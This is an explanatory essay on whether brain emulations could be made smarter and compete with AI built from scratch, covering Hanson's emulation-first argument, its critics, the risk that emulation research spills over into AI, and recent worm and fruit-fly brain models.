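# Could Brain Emulations Be Made Smarter, and Could They Compete with AI Built from Scratch?

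## What is a brain emulation, and what would competing with AI mean?

A brain emulation, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and real progress so far has been limited to animals as small as worms and flies. An emulated person would be a machine with a person's abilities. Since the 1990s, some writers have expected such machines to arrive before anyone worked out how to design an intelligent program. Others expect emulations to arrive late and then fall behind. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an emulation, what it would compete against, and what "smarter" means for a mind that its owner can copy or speed up.

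### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern laptop run an old console's games by reproducing what the console's processor and memory did, though usually not the electronics underneath. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the word to brains and distinguished it from "simulation". A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

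They also give a strict definition. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. A rule f determines the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g determines its behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own states X(t) and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

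A real brain probably can't be emulated under this definition, as Sandberg and Bostrom admit. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passes this test does something the original might have done, even if the original would have done something else.

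*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

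How much of the brain does a model need before it counts? On their companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same team list five minimum criteria:

- The model covers approximately all the neurons.
- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other).
- It distinguishes between types of cell.
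- It treats each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires but has no shape of its own.
- It runs on the timescale of neuronal spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send.

In the report's text, "whole brain" means at least 90% of the neurons. The website's definition is stricter, requiring 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Either definition is only a minimum requirement. A model could meet it and still predict the animal's behaviour badly, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure.

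The list omits learning. The report grades models separately on plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes its own synapses. This omission matters a good deal for whether emulations could compete with AI. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a "frozen" emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories. That would make it a very poor employee. To hold down a job, an emulation also needs the right update rules, which determine how neurons and synapses change with experience over seconds to years. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* includes this requirement in its definition of an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales.

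Building any emulation takes three capabilities. The first is recording activity. Researchers measure when neurons fire in a living animal, which reveals properties of each cell that the wiring alone does not and provides data to check the model against. The second is mapping structure. Researchers preserve a dead brain, image it finely enough to see individual synapses, and trace which neurons connect to which, destroying the brain in the process. The third is modelling. Researchers use both kinds of data to build a computer simulation of the brain, then connect it to a real or virtual body.

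These requirements deliberately exclude an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change. Someone could have both without knowing why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. The requirements also leave open whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. Those questions can wait, because competition concerns what an emulation can do.

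### The rivals

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, separates emulation from two other routes to machines with human-level abilities. One is AI built from scratch, which he calls *de novo*, where programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence without copying anyone's brain. Today's large language models are in this category. Their artificial neurons descend from simplified models of biological ones, and their training text comes from people, but making them doesn't involve reading information from any individual's brain. The diary model is also AI built from scratch, even if it sounds very much like the diarist.

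The other route is brain-inspired or "neuromorphic" AI, in which researchers borrow certain key features of the brain's architecture to build a system that resembles human brains in some respects but isn't a copy of any. It differs from emulation by degree. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's later book, explains that copying the brain very closely gives an emulation, while copying a few key insights could give an AI that is very unlike a human. Eth notes that a model of a generic human brain, wired like a typical person's but not like any particular person's, falls somewhere in between.

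He also says that brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding of how brains work than emulation does, but less knowledge of their details. The two draw on much the same neuroscience and hardware, though, so money spent on emulation may produce a brain-inspired AI first.

### Three ways of being smarter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading-group notes, explains them using the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

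A *speed* gain means doing what a person does, but faster, like a baker who makes the usual cake in half an hour instead of an hour. A *collective* gain comes from having more minds at work or organising them better, as when the bakery hires nine more bakers. A *quality* gain is an improvement in the thinking itself, as when the baker makes a cake that nobody in the shop could have made before, however long they took.

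These gains are not interchangeable. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side may be only a little quicker than one. Collective gains need work that can be split into parts, and the people doing those parts then have to communicate. Still, Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others. For example, a fast enough mind would have time to work out how to build a better one.

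For an emulation, a speed gain would come from better hardware or more efficient code, and a collective gain from making copies. Neither requires anyone to know how the brain works. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind that thinks just 10% faster than its equal gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year. A quality gain requires somebody to alter the brain and to know, or find out, which alterations help. So someone who says that emulations would soon be smarter than we are may not be contradicting someone who says that they would be very hard to make smarter. The first may be thinking of a thousand fast copies of a good engineer, and the second of a single engineer with a better brain.

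### What it would mean to compete

*Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for AI Impacts in 2020 about proposals for safe AI, defines most of the terms used here. A system is date-competitive if its makers can create it before rival systems exist, or not much later. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more than its rivals to build and run, and performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as they do. All three of Bostrom's gains contribute to performance.

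Whether cost, performance or completion date matters most depends on the kind of race. Kokotajlo imagines a case in which reaching some level of ability lets one project pull away from everyone else. In that case, a rival whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually, across several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome. He adds that a classic objection to emulating trustworthy people first, and letting them handle the rest, is that brain-inspired AI will probably arrive before the emulations do.

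To compete, emulations would first have to arrive before AI built from scratch is already doing the work they would have done. They would also have to do that work at a comparable cost. That cost is best measured per hour of human-level work rather than per hour of machine time, because an emulation running at five times real time experiences five hours for every hour on the clock.

Kokotajlo's definitions compare systems at a given moment, so competing with AI must also include improving at a comparable rate. Two systems that are equally capable this year will not stay that way if one improves twice as fast. Eth expects emulations to fall behind because the brain's architecture constrains them. He thinks AI built from scratch can improve faster and eventually become more capable.

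### The sceptical argument

Sceptics have made their case in various ways, but its core comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A first emulation is hard to reach, because unfinished emulations do no human-level work.
2. A brain is hard to improve once someone has copied it.
3. Improvements threaten the emulation's behavioural stability, meaning its sanity, skills, personality and values.
4. AI built from scratch gains ability as computing power grows.
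5. So emulations are unlikely to outpace AI built from scratch.

Premise (1) is partly about money. Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, complains that a technology that doesn't work has no applications, and so is unlikely to attract funding or research. An AI program can be profitable long before it matches a person, but half an emulated brain perhaps can't be, and a nearly complete one could be worse than useless. Even *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an early and enthusiastic statement of the opposite view, concedes that most models that are not quite good enough would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, for example because they get the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong.

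The claim that a copied brain is hard to improve also rests on how emulation works. If the main attraction of emulation is that nobody has to understand the brain to copy it, then its owners may have a working mind and no idea what to change. Tyler calls the brain "unmaintainable", like most other products of random mutation and natural selection. Premise (3) is that a change that does raise ability may damage something else. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* supports this by arguing that minor biochemical disturbances already alter personality and thinking substantially, and that making someone much smarter is a far larger intervention.

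Eth describes a loop between computing power and algorithms, in which better hardware lets researchers test algorithms faster and use computation-heavy methods to design new ones, and better algorithms in turn help to design chips. Emulations would benefit from more computing power too, since their owners could run them faster or run more of them. The sceptic therefore has to argue that the extra power also improves the quality of AI built from scratch.

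"Bootstrapping" comes up on both sides of this argument and has two senses. It can mean getting from partial results to a first working emulation, which is the difficulty in premise (1). It can also mean using emulations to produce better emulations, which faces the obstacles in (2) and (3). This second sense is close to Bostrom's "seed AI", a modest AI that becomes an impressive one by improving its own architecture. Success at one kind of bootstrapping doesn't guarantee success at the other. Neuroscientists might struggle for a century to produce the first emulation and then find it easy to improve, or they might produce one early and be unable to improve it.

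None of the premises covers running costs. The 2026 memo gives these as a separate reason for doubt, and they could make emulations commercially unviable even if every numbered premise were false. The conclusion also leaves open whether emulations are worth building. Eth accepts that AI built from scratch would eventually overtake emulations, but would still like to have emulations first because he thinks they could help build the more powerful AI safely.

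Not everyone who rejects a premise sides with emulations, either. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* flatly denies (2), arguing that emulations would be very easy to alter and improve. It concludes that people who wanted productive workers would then switch to improved, brain-inspired versions. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* undercuts (1) by arguing that partial emulations are far from useless, but it says the benefit goes to people developing other kinds of AI.

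Among writers more hopeful about emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom dispute premise (1). They think partial results would be useful enough in research and engineering to justify their cost well before anyone can run a whole brain. In their view, a complete parts list of a brain could do for neuroscience what genomics did for cell biology, and brain-inspired devices would be useful for pattern recognition. Sotala, who surveys the advantages of both kinds of digital mind without favoring either, grants that emulations may find it harder than designed AI to modify themselves. His answer to (2) and (3) is trial and error. An emulation could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try a different alteration on each, test them over a long period and delete the ones that turned out badly.

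Hanson has less need to dispute either of those premises, because the emulations in his scenario transform the economy mainly through speed and copying. He denies premise (4), arguing that computers as powerful as the brain might well exist long before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence.

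## Why did some people expect emulations before human-level AI?

Hanson is an economist who worked on AI at Lockheed and then at NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 1994 he published the case for emulations arriving before human-level AI. He denied that better computers would soon bring human-level AI, and he argued that copying a brain might well be easier than designing a mind.

### Copying without understanding

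His argument runs as follows.

1. The brain is one of the most complex systems anyone knows of. Designing an intelligent system from scratch may be as hard as understanding the brain, and so may take a very long time.
2. Computers keep improving in the meantime, and reach roughly the brain's computing power first.
3. Neuroscientists learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. For each unit they need to know only what internal states it can be in and how its interactions change those states.
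4. Engineers take a brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and assemble a model of the whole. If the unit models are good enough, the whole will respond to the world much as the original did.
5. No program can yet do what a person does, so the copy can earn money that no program can. Investors pay for more copies.

Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software. A programmer who knows the language an old program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing what the program is for. In this comparison, the language is the rules that synapses and cells follow. He saw AI research as an attempt to write an equally good program from scratch, which requires knowing what to write.

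He also thought that good enough unit models exist, because the physics and chemistry of the brain are local and finite, and brains tolerate small disturbances such as the effects of caffeine. A model that is slightly wrong about every cell should therefore still behave recognisably like the original brain. He admitted that such a model may be hard to find.

The first step has much weaker support. In a footnote, he bases it on his impression from nine years of AI research and adds that many AI researchers disagree.

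He meant something narrow by AI being hard. He allowed that computers might beat people at many specific tasks and make people many times more productive. But by his economic test, AI falls short of human level as long as withdrawing a large share of human labour would still cut output by a large share. A machine that beats people at chess, or at almost any other single task, therefore doesn't refute him.

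The fifth step depends on the first. If AI could already do the work, nobody would pay to create emulated workers for their labour. The order of arrival therefore affects how much money goes into emulation, and if AI looks likely to arrive first, emulation projects may struggle to raise enough to finish. Hanson considered this possibility and advised readers to prepare for it as they would for emulations, by diversifying their assets and saving more.

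### Two to four centuries

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that his area of AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. He had presented a paper at the main international AI conference in 1991 and had just presented another at a conference on probabilistic AI, where a few other veterans roughly agreed with his estimate. The demonstration that impressed him most there was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% both relevant and worth saying about the video.

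At the same pace, a field that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years would need 400 years to cover all of it, and a field that covers 10% would need 200. In his view, a broadly capable AI would take even longer because it would need human-level ability in most subfields, not just the typical one.

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a world run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expected cheap emulations within perhaps a century. After a century at the polled rate of progress, AI would be a quarter to half of the way to human level. This fits the book's assumption that AI will be less than halfway there when emulations arrive, so that employers will want emulated labour for a long time.

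That period may be short in calendar time. Hanson has expressed his AI forecast in doublings of the world economy, because he thinks AI advances roughly in step with innovation elsewhere. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries amount to twenty doublings. In Hanson's emulation economy, a doubling takes less than a month, so twenty would take under two years. His own estimate for the whole era is a year or two. That might feel very long to emulations running a thousand times faster than people. For everyone else, the emulation-first view means that emulations would arrive after a very long wait and precede human-level AI by a fairly short time.

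Hanson kept adding answers to his poll until 2017, and some fall outside the usual summary of 5 to 10%. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, but Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that computers had already reached or passed human level at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, said 10%. Experts in such similar fields probably differed this much because they were answering different questions.

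All four respondents who reported acceleration answered in May 2014 or later. Three of them said it had begun only in the last few years, about when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was spreading through the field. A linear extrapolation from the previous twenty years would barely reflect such recent acceleration.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same method to a larger survey from 2016. The answers Hanson collected implied that human-level AI was 372 years away, while the 2016 answers implied 36 years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of those who answered Hanson's question about it. Experience explains some of the gap, since answers from people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years. The choice of field also explains some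 of it, since answers about machine learning or deep learning as a whole, rather than a narrow subfield, implied 32 years.

Hanson had asked people to judge their fields as they were conceived twenty years before, sensibly wanting to stop respondents from picking out areas that had since done well. The drawback is that a general method invented later, and useful in all the old fields at once, shows up in their answers slowly, if at all.

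Extending the trend in a straight line for 372 years also assumes that computing power will keep growing at the same rate. Over the twenty years in question, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. Another 372 years of such growth would give them 1000^(372/20), or about 10^56, times as much computing power as today, and hardly anybody thinks that a human-level mind requires that much. Hanson could reply that computing power will stop growing long before then and that progress will slow down when it does, but that would be a different forecast, which the poll could not support.

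### Why copy the bird?

Tyler criticises the porting comparison. When programmers emulate an old processor, nearly all the complexity is in the programs they want to run. The emulator is relatively simple, which makes it worth building. Tyler argues that a brain's large-scale structure mostly organises itself out of the behaviour of small parts and contact with the environment. Much of the complexity is therefore in the parts, which the emulator has to get right. A brain also has no clean division between program and machine.

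This is a good reason to doubt that step 3 is the easy part, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is possible. If all brains share roughly the same rules for neurons and synapses, and people differ mainly in their wiring, scientists have to work out the rules only once, however complicated they are.

Running a brain emulation at a useful speed may also require understanding how the brain works. By one account, even the fastest modern computer can't simulate every transistor in the 1972 arcade game *Pong* fast enough to play it in real time. Programmers get old games to run by working out what the circuits do and reproducing that instead. If brains are similar, copying the parts without understanding them may produce a correct model that is too slow to be of much use.

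Tyler argues more broadly that engineers don't usually copy biology in detail. They did not learn to fly by scanning birds, water filters are not copies of kidneys, and solar panels don't look much like leaves. He accepts that studying the brain can provide clues, but he disagrees with the expectation that a scanned brain will be running before any other kind of intelligent machine. He thinks that once other intelligent machines exist, few people will care about emulation, much as few people now work on aeroplanes with flapping wings.

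Hanson responds to the aeroplane analogy by arguing that engineers could build aeroplanes without copying birds because they had worked out what wings do, whereas nobody had worked out what brains do. That response would be strong if understanding the brain were the only alternative to copying it.

Training turned out to be a third way to build intelligence. Developers of large language models choose an architecture, a training objective and a great deal of data, and the training process produces the system. They can read every number in the finished network but have no theory of how it reasons. Training let them largely avoid designing intelligence by hand, which was the difficulty in Step 1.

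Tyler came closer to anticipating this. One attraction of emulation is that a copied adult brain is already educated. Tyler replied that education is slow only for robots that have to learn in the physical world, and that a machine can learn quickly if its training data is on the internet.

His economic predictions have a mixed record. He expected the best-placed backers to be organisations such as search companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency, which would want an enormous system with superhuman abilities and have no use for a human-sized mind that needed a body. He was about half right about who has paid for large AI models and why. He also thought economic pressure would steer early machine intelligence away from competing with people, but leading AI companies now say openly that they want to automate people's jobs.

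### A few big insights or very many small ones

Hanson's most persistent opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The two debated at length in 2008 on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI able to improve its own design, and that such an AI could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Someone who believes this has little reason to average the progress of AI's subfields to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because twenty years of slow work on speech or planning is weak evidence of when someone will make a discovery that makes separate work on each unnecessary.

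Hanson thinks that discoveries of that size almost never happen. He expects broadly capable machines to come from a whole economy slowly accumulating tools and abilities, each useful for a few things. He bases this on the history of other technologies. A new technology displaces an old one nearly everywhere when its advantage comes from one or a few key innovations, as with asphalt roads or air-conditioning. When the uses are varied and the improvements are many and small, the old technology stays in use. For example, people invented cities ten thousand years ago, and about half of humanity still lives outside them.

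Mental work is extremely varied, so on this view AI should take it over gradually. Human brains do have one general weakness, in that their hardware doesn't improve. Emulations would remove that weakness, since they could run on the same computers as AI. Hanson even expects emulations to win back some jobs that people had lost to software. In his book, he gave at least a 5% chance, all things considered, that its scenario would be a useful guide to the future. He later raised that to 80% after thinking about the size of innovations.

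In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he drew the consequence for timing. The AI boom of the day looked to him like the earlier ones. If progress comes in small steps and nobody knows how many remain, there is no good reason to think that human-level AI is five years away rather than, say, halfway off. He distrusted experts who said fifty years, because they give quite different dates when the question is put differently. (His own poll of experts seems open to the same complaint.)

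Neither man described what followed very well. No single project discovered a secret and left the others behind. Several companies have models of similar ability, and each generation has improved on the one before, which is more like Hanson's picture. But the improvements came largely from one family of methods, applied to translation, programming, images and many other areas that his respondents had treated as separate fields, each with its own distance to cover. This matters more to whether emulations or human-level AI would come first than the number of teams involved, because Hanson got his estimate of centuries by adding up the fields one at a time.

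### Who would use the parts first?

Even if Hanson was right that modelling the brain's parts is the easier approach, AI developers can use it too. Eth warned that, because the two fields overlap, money for emulation may produce brain-inspired AI first. Opponents of emulation research have since developed that warning into a much fuller argument.

The argument is that emulating a person requires nearly everything, including the update rules and whatever keeps the person sane, while an AI developer needs only the pieces that add ability. The pieces will become available at different times, because some parts of the brain are far easier to reach, record or model than others. So at some point researchers will be able to reproduce useful pieces of a brain but not a person.

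A team that can copy a whole human brain could presumably have copied a patch of cortex, or a mouse's brain, some years earlier. Someone else could then take the patch, or the method for making it, enlarge it, and train the result by ordinary machine learning until it did something valuable. The result wouldn't have to be human, stay stable over a lifetime, or resemble any particular person. If all the early effort went into building a scanner, the research could yield nothing until near the end and then everything at once, but that would be a strange way for neuroscience to develop.

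An emulation project could try to keep its partial results from spreading in three ways, each with a difficulty. It could work in secret, but a very large staff would have to keep the secret for many years. It could try to copy the brain without understanding any of it, which is the purest form of Hanson's original idea. In practice, though, the team would need to test its methods on small pieces, and an AI company would want those methods. Finally, it could leave out the update rules, but opponents doubt that a frozen emulation would be much more useful than a language model.

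Machine learning could fill the gaps in the brain data, but a model with trained substitutes for the missing learning rules might act like the original brain for thirty seconds and then gradually start to behave differently. Its makers would still lack an emulation, but they would have shown everyone how to turn part of a brain into a working AI.

The company Flourish, which reportedly has $500 million in funding, employs neuroscientists who hope to find the brain's "core algorithm".

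The weak point in the opponents' argument is that, as they concede, not much seems to have passed from neuroscience into AI so far. They say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough to have anything worth taking. That may be true, but it also means that past experience can't confirm their argument.

Some people who share the general worry would make an exception for mapping connectomes. They argue that a snapshot of an animal's cortex might in principle reveal what the animal knows, whereas an AI developer would want to know how it works out something new. Others doubt that detailed copying would reveal any general principle of intelligence, given how little anyone has learned from having complete access to the inside of a language model. This second argument is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI company doesn't need a general principle if a piece copied from the brain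 works when trained.

Emulations arrive before human-level AI only if pieces of the brain are useless to AI developers and AI research is also very slow. In 1994, Hanson could reasonably believe both. If the pieces are useful, brain-inspired systems probably come first. Even if they are useless and the spillover argument is wrong, ordinary AI research could still reach human level before emulations do.

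### The one-day estimate

How large is the spillover? A rough calculation from 2026, which its author produced with the help of the AI model Claude, puts the effect of a $100 million investment in emulation at about one day. That is, human-level AI would arrive about a day sooner than it otherwise would. The calculation multiplies two factors:

acceleration in years = F1 × F2

F1 is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. F2 is the $100 million investment divided by annual worldwide spending on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to AI. The time until human-level AI cancels out. If human-level AI is twice as far off, the $100 million is half as large a share of all the neuroscience done by then, but neuroscience has twice as much AI progress to contribute to.

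| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| F2: $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The value of F1 rests partly on a list of twenty advances in deep learning. Neuroscience contributed directly to two of them, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network used for images. It had a weak connection to five and none to the other thirteen, which include the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Counted generously, neuroscience contributed about 20% of the progress over the field's whole history, about 5% over the last fifteen years, and almost nothing over the last five. Spending also suggests a small contribution. Companies and governments put $100–200 billion a year into AI research and development and perhaps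 $2–4 billion into neuroscience relevant to computation, so if neuroscience contributed much more than 2%, AI companies would be badly misallocating their money. The final estimate has an average of 3%, and its most likely single value is zero.

F2 inconsistently puts annual spending on relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion, half the figure that the same calculation uses for F1. Using the larger figure would reduce the result from one day to less than half a day. That difference shouldn't much trouble anyone worried about spillovers, but it shows how rough the numbers are.

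F1 is the more serious problem because it is a historical average. If the spillover argument is right, that average will stop applying once researchers can reproduce the brain's learning rules, which past neuroscientists could not do. The author does consider a sudden breakthrough. The high value of 10% comes from a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI five years, which averages one year saved per decade. With breakthroughs like that, an average of a few days is a poor description of what might happen, because the money would almost always make no difference and would very occasionally help to save years.

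F2 also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation contributes as much to AI as the average dollar spent on neuroscience. But emulation projects focus on how neurons compute and learn, so money spent on them could easily contribute more.

The one-day estimate is best read as an answer to a donor who asks whether another $100 million would do noticeable harm, which it probably wouldn't. Opponents of emulation research are asking what would happen if a programme many times larger came close to success, so one can accept the estimate and still agree with them.

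### The order of arrival now

Hanson still thought human-level AI was far off in the interview *When will computers be smarter than humans*, from the time when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He put his median date for it at about 2150, was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He recalled reading about dramatic AI demonstrations as a physics student in 1983, concluding that human-level AI must be near, and leaving for Silicon Valley. He said similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950.

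He thought emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. This is a much weaker claim than saying AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive.

Most others who compare the two now expect the opposite order. The person who made the one-day estimate expects human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, with a human emulation coming too late to overlap much with that period. He says basically everyone who has thought about the question agrees, though Hanson is at least one exception. The forecast also depends on funding, since AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year and emulation probably tens of millions. Funding on AI's scale could bring emulations a good deal sooner, but nobody seems likely to provide it while AI is doing so well, which is the reverse of the fifth step in Hanson's argument.

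AI has progressed faster than he assumed. In 2016 Kautz estimated that twenty years of work on language had covered a tenth of the distance to human level. Language models now converse, translate and write software, which is much more than a few percent of further progress. It has become very hard to defend the assumption that AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. It is also very hard to defend the idea that we must either understand a mind or copy one, since developers train capable systems without doing either.

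Hanson prefers to measure AI by what people pay for it, and by that measure it was contributing very little when he gave the interview. AI companies' revenues have grown enormously since then, but they are still small compared with the world's wages. By this test, one can still argue that human-level AI has not arrived, but it is harder to argue that it must be a century away.

The premises about brains are in much the same position as in 1994. A language model's ability to write good software is not evidence about whether a neuron has a simple enough set of states and rules to model, or whether a brain assembled from such models would behave like its original. If Hanson was right about those premises, emulation is still possible but no longer has the lead over AI that he expected. That is a question for neuroscience, where the best evidence so far comes from worms, flies and mice.

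## How close is anyone to a working emulation?

Nobody has yet emulated any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons, well enough to reproduce most of what it does. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for worms and flies, and models built on those diagrams reproduce some behaviours. They have only fragments of the wiring diagrams for mice and people. They also don't have a good account of how synapses change with experience in any species, and an emulation can't learn without one.

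### Forty years of the worm

In 1986, biologists published the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The work took fifteen years and included tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. They pieced the map together from five animals. Later teams mapped about ten more and found that two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections.

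A wiring diagram is probably far from enough for an emulation, since the worm's has been available for decades and nobody has a working emulation of the worm. One obstacle is that signals don't always follow the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often spread in ways that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, the largest group of these chemicals.

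BAAIWorm, from 2024, is probably the most advanced model of the worm. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell), and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The neurons sense the simulated surroundings and move the body, which changes what they sense next. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does.

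BAAIWorm does nothing else. Real worms also sleep, search the area when their food disappears, and learn to approach smells they have previously encountered with food. BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and cannot learn.

Its match with real brain activity is also weaker evidence than it looks. The modellers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping similar cells. They then searched for synaptic strengths that made the whole network behave like recorded worms. Many different combinations might have produced that behaviour, and nobody knows which one real worms have.

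More recordings would narrow the possibilities, but recordings are surprisingly scarce. Nobody has recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once. One group didn't try to reproduce the biology and instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in their results continues, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

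### From a fly's wiring to its behaviour

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and its brain works more like ours because most signals travel as spikes. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it.

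Philip Shiu and colleagues, then at Berkeley, turned this map into a working model in the same year. They treated every cell as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has a voltage V that incoming signals push up or down and that otherwise leaks back to a resting level:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

The constant τ determines how fast the voltage leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and each neuron it connects to receives a push of this size:

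push = sign × number of synapses × W

The number of synapses comes from FlyWire. The sign is positive if a neuron excites its neighbours and negative if it inhibits them, and a separate program predicts which from the electron-microscope images. W, the strength of one synapse, is the same across the whole brain and is the only value the team had to fit. They chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

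The team then stimulated the model's taste neurons, noted which other neurons became active, and checked the results in living flies. In some experiments they imaged the neurons' activity. In others they silenced a neuron that feeding depended on in the model, or used light to activate a neuron that, according to the model, should make the fly extend its proboscis without any sugar. They tested the circuit for cleaning the antennae in similar ways. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

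This is a very good result for a model with one adjustable number, W, because nobody could have tuned it to fit 164 separate findings. But the findings cover only feeding and grooming. *Муха на экране* ("The fly on the screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that the success rate falls to 84% without the experiments that used light to control neurons.

The model is also severely simplified. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constant, because nobody can measure these values cell by cell. The model has no activity until someone stimulates it, whereas a real brain is always active. It also treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory ones, although these chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves.

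The model includes over 127,400 neurons, or about 91.5% of the mapped brain. That meets the 90% threshold in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, but not the 95% threshold on their website. A model can evidently come close to the minimum criteria for an emulation while lacking learning, hormones and any activity at rest.

No one has shown that the fly brain model copies a particular fly. Its wiring came from one dead female, and the experiments that tested it used other flies. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left, so tests on other flies can't show whether the model has the habits of the fly whose brain was mapped.

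### Eon's fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's figures as more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Those numbers describe the brain model, which was largely Shiu's from 2024. (Shiu is now Eon's chief engineer.) Most of the other parts were also already public:

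| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | FlyWire | Measured in one fly |
| Activity of neurons | Shiu's 2024 model | Measured wiring, predicted signs, the same cell properties everywhere |
| Vision | Another 2024 model | Measured wiring, with other values trained on detecting motion |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an open-source model | Anatomy from X-ray scans, run in a physics simulator |
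| Link from neurons to joints | Eon | Engineering, partly trained |

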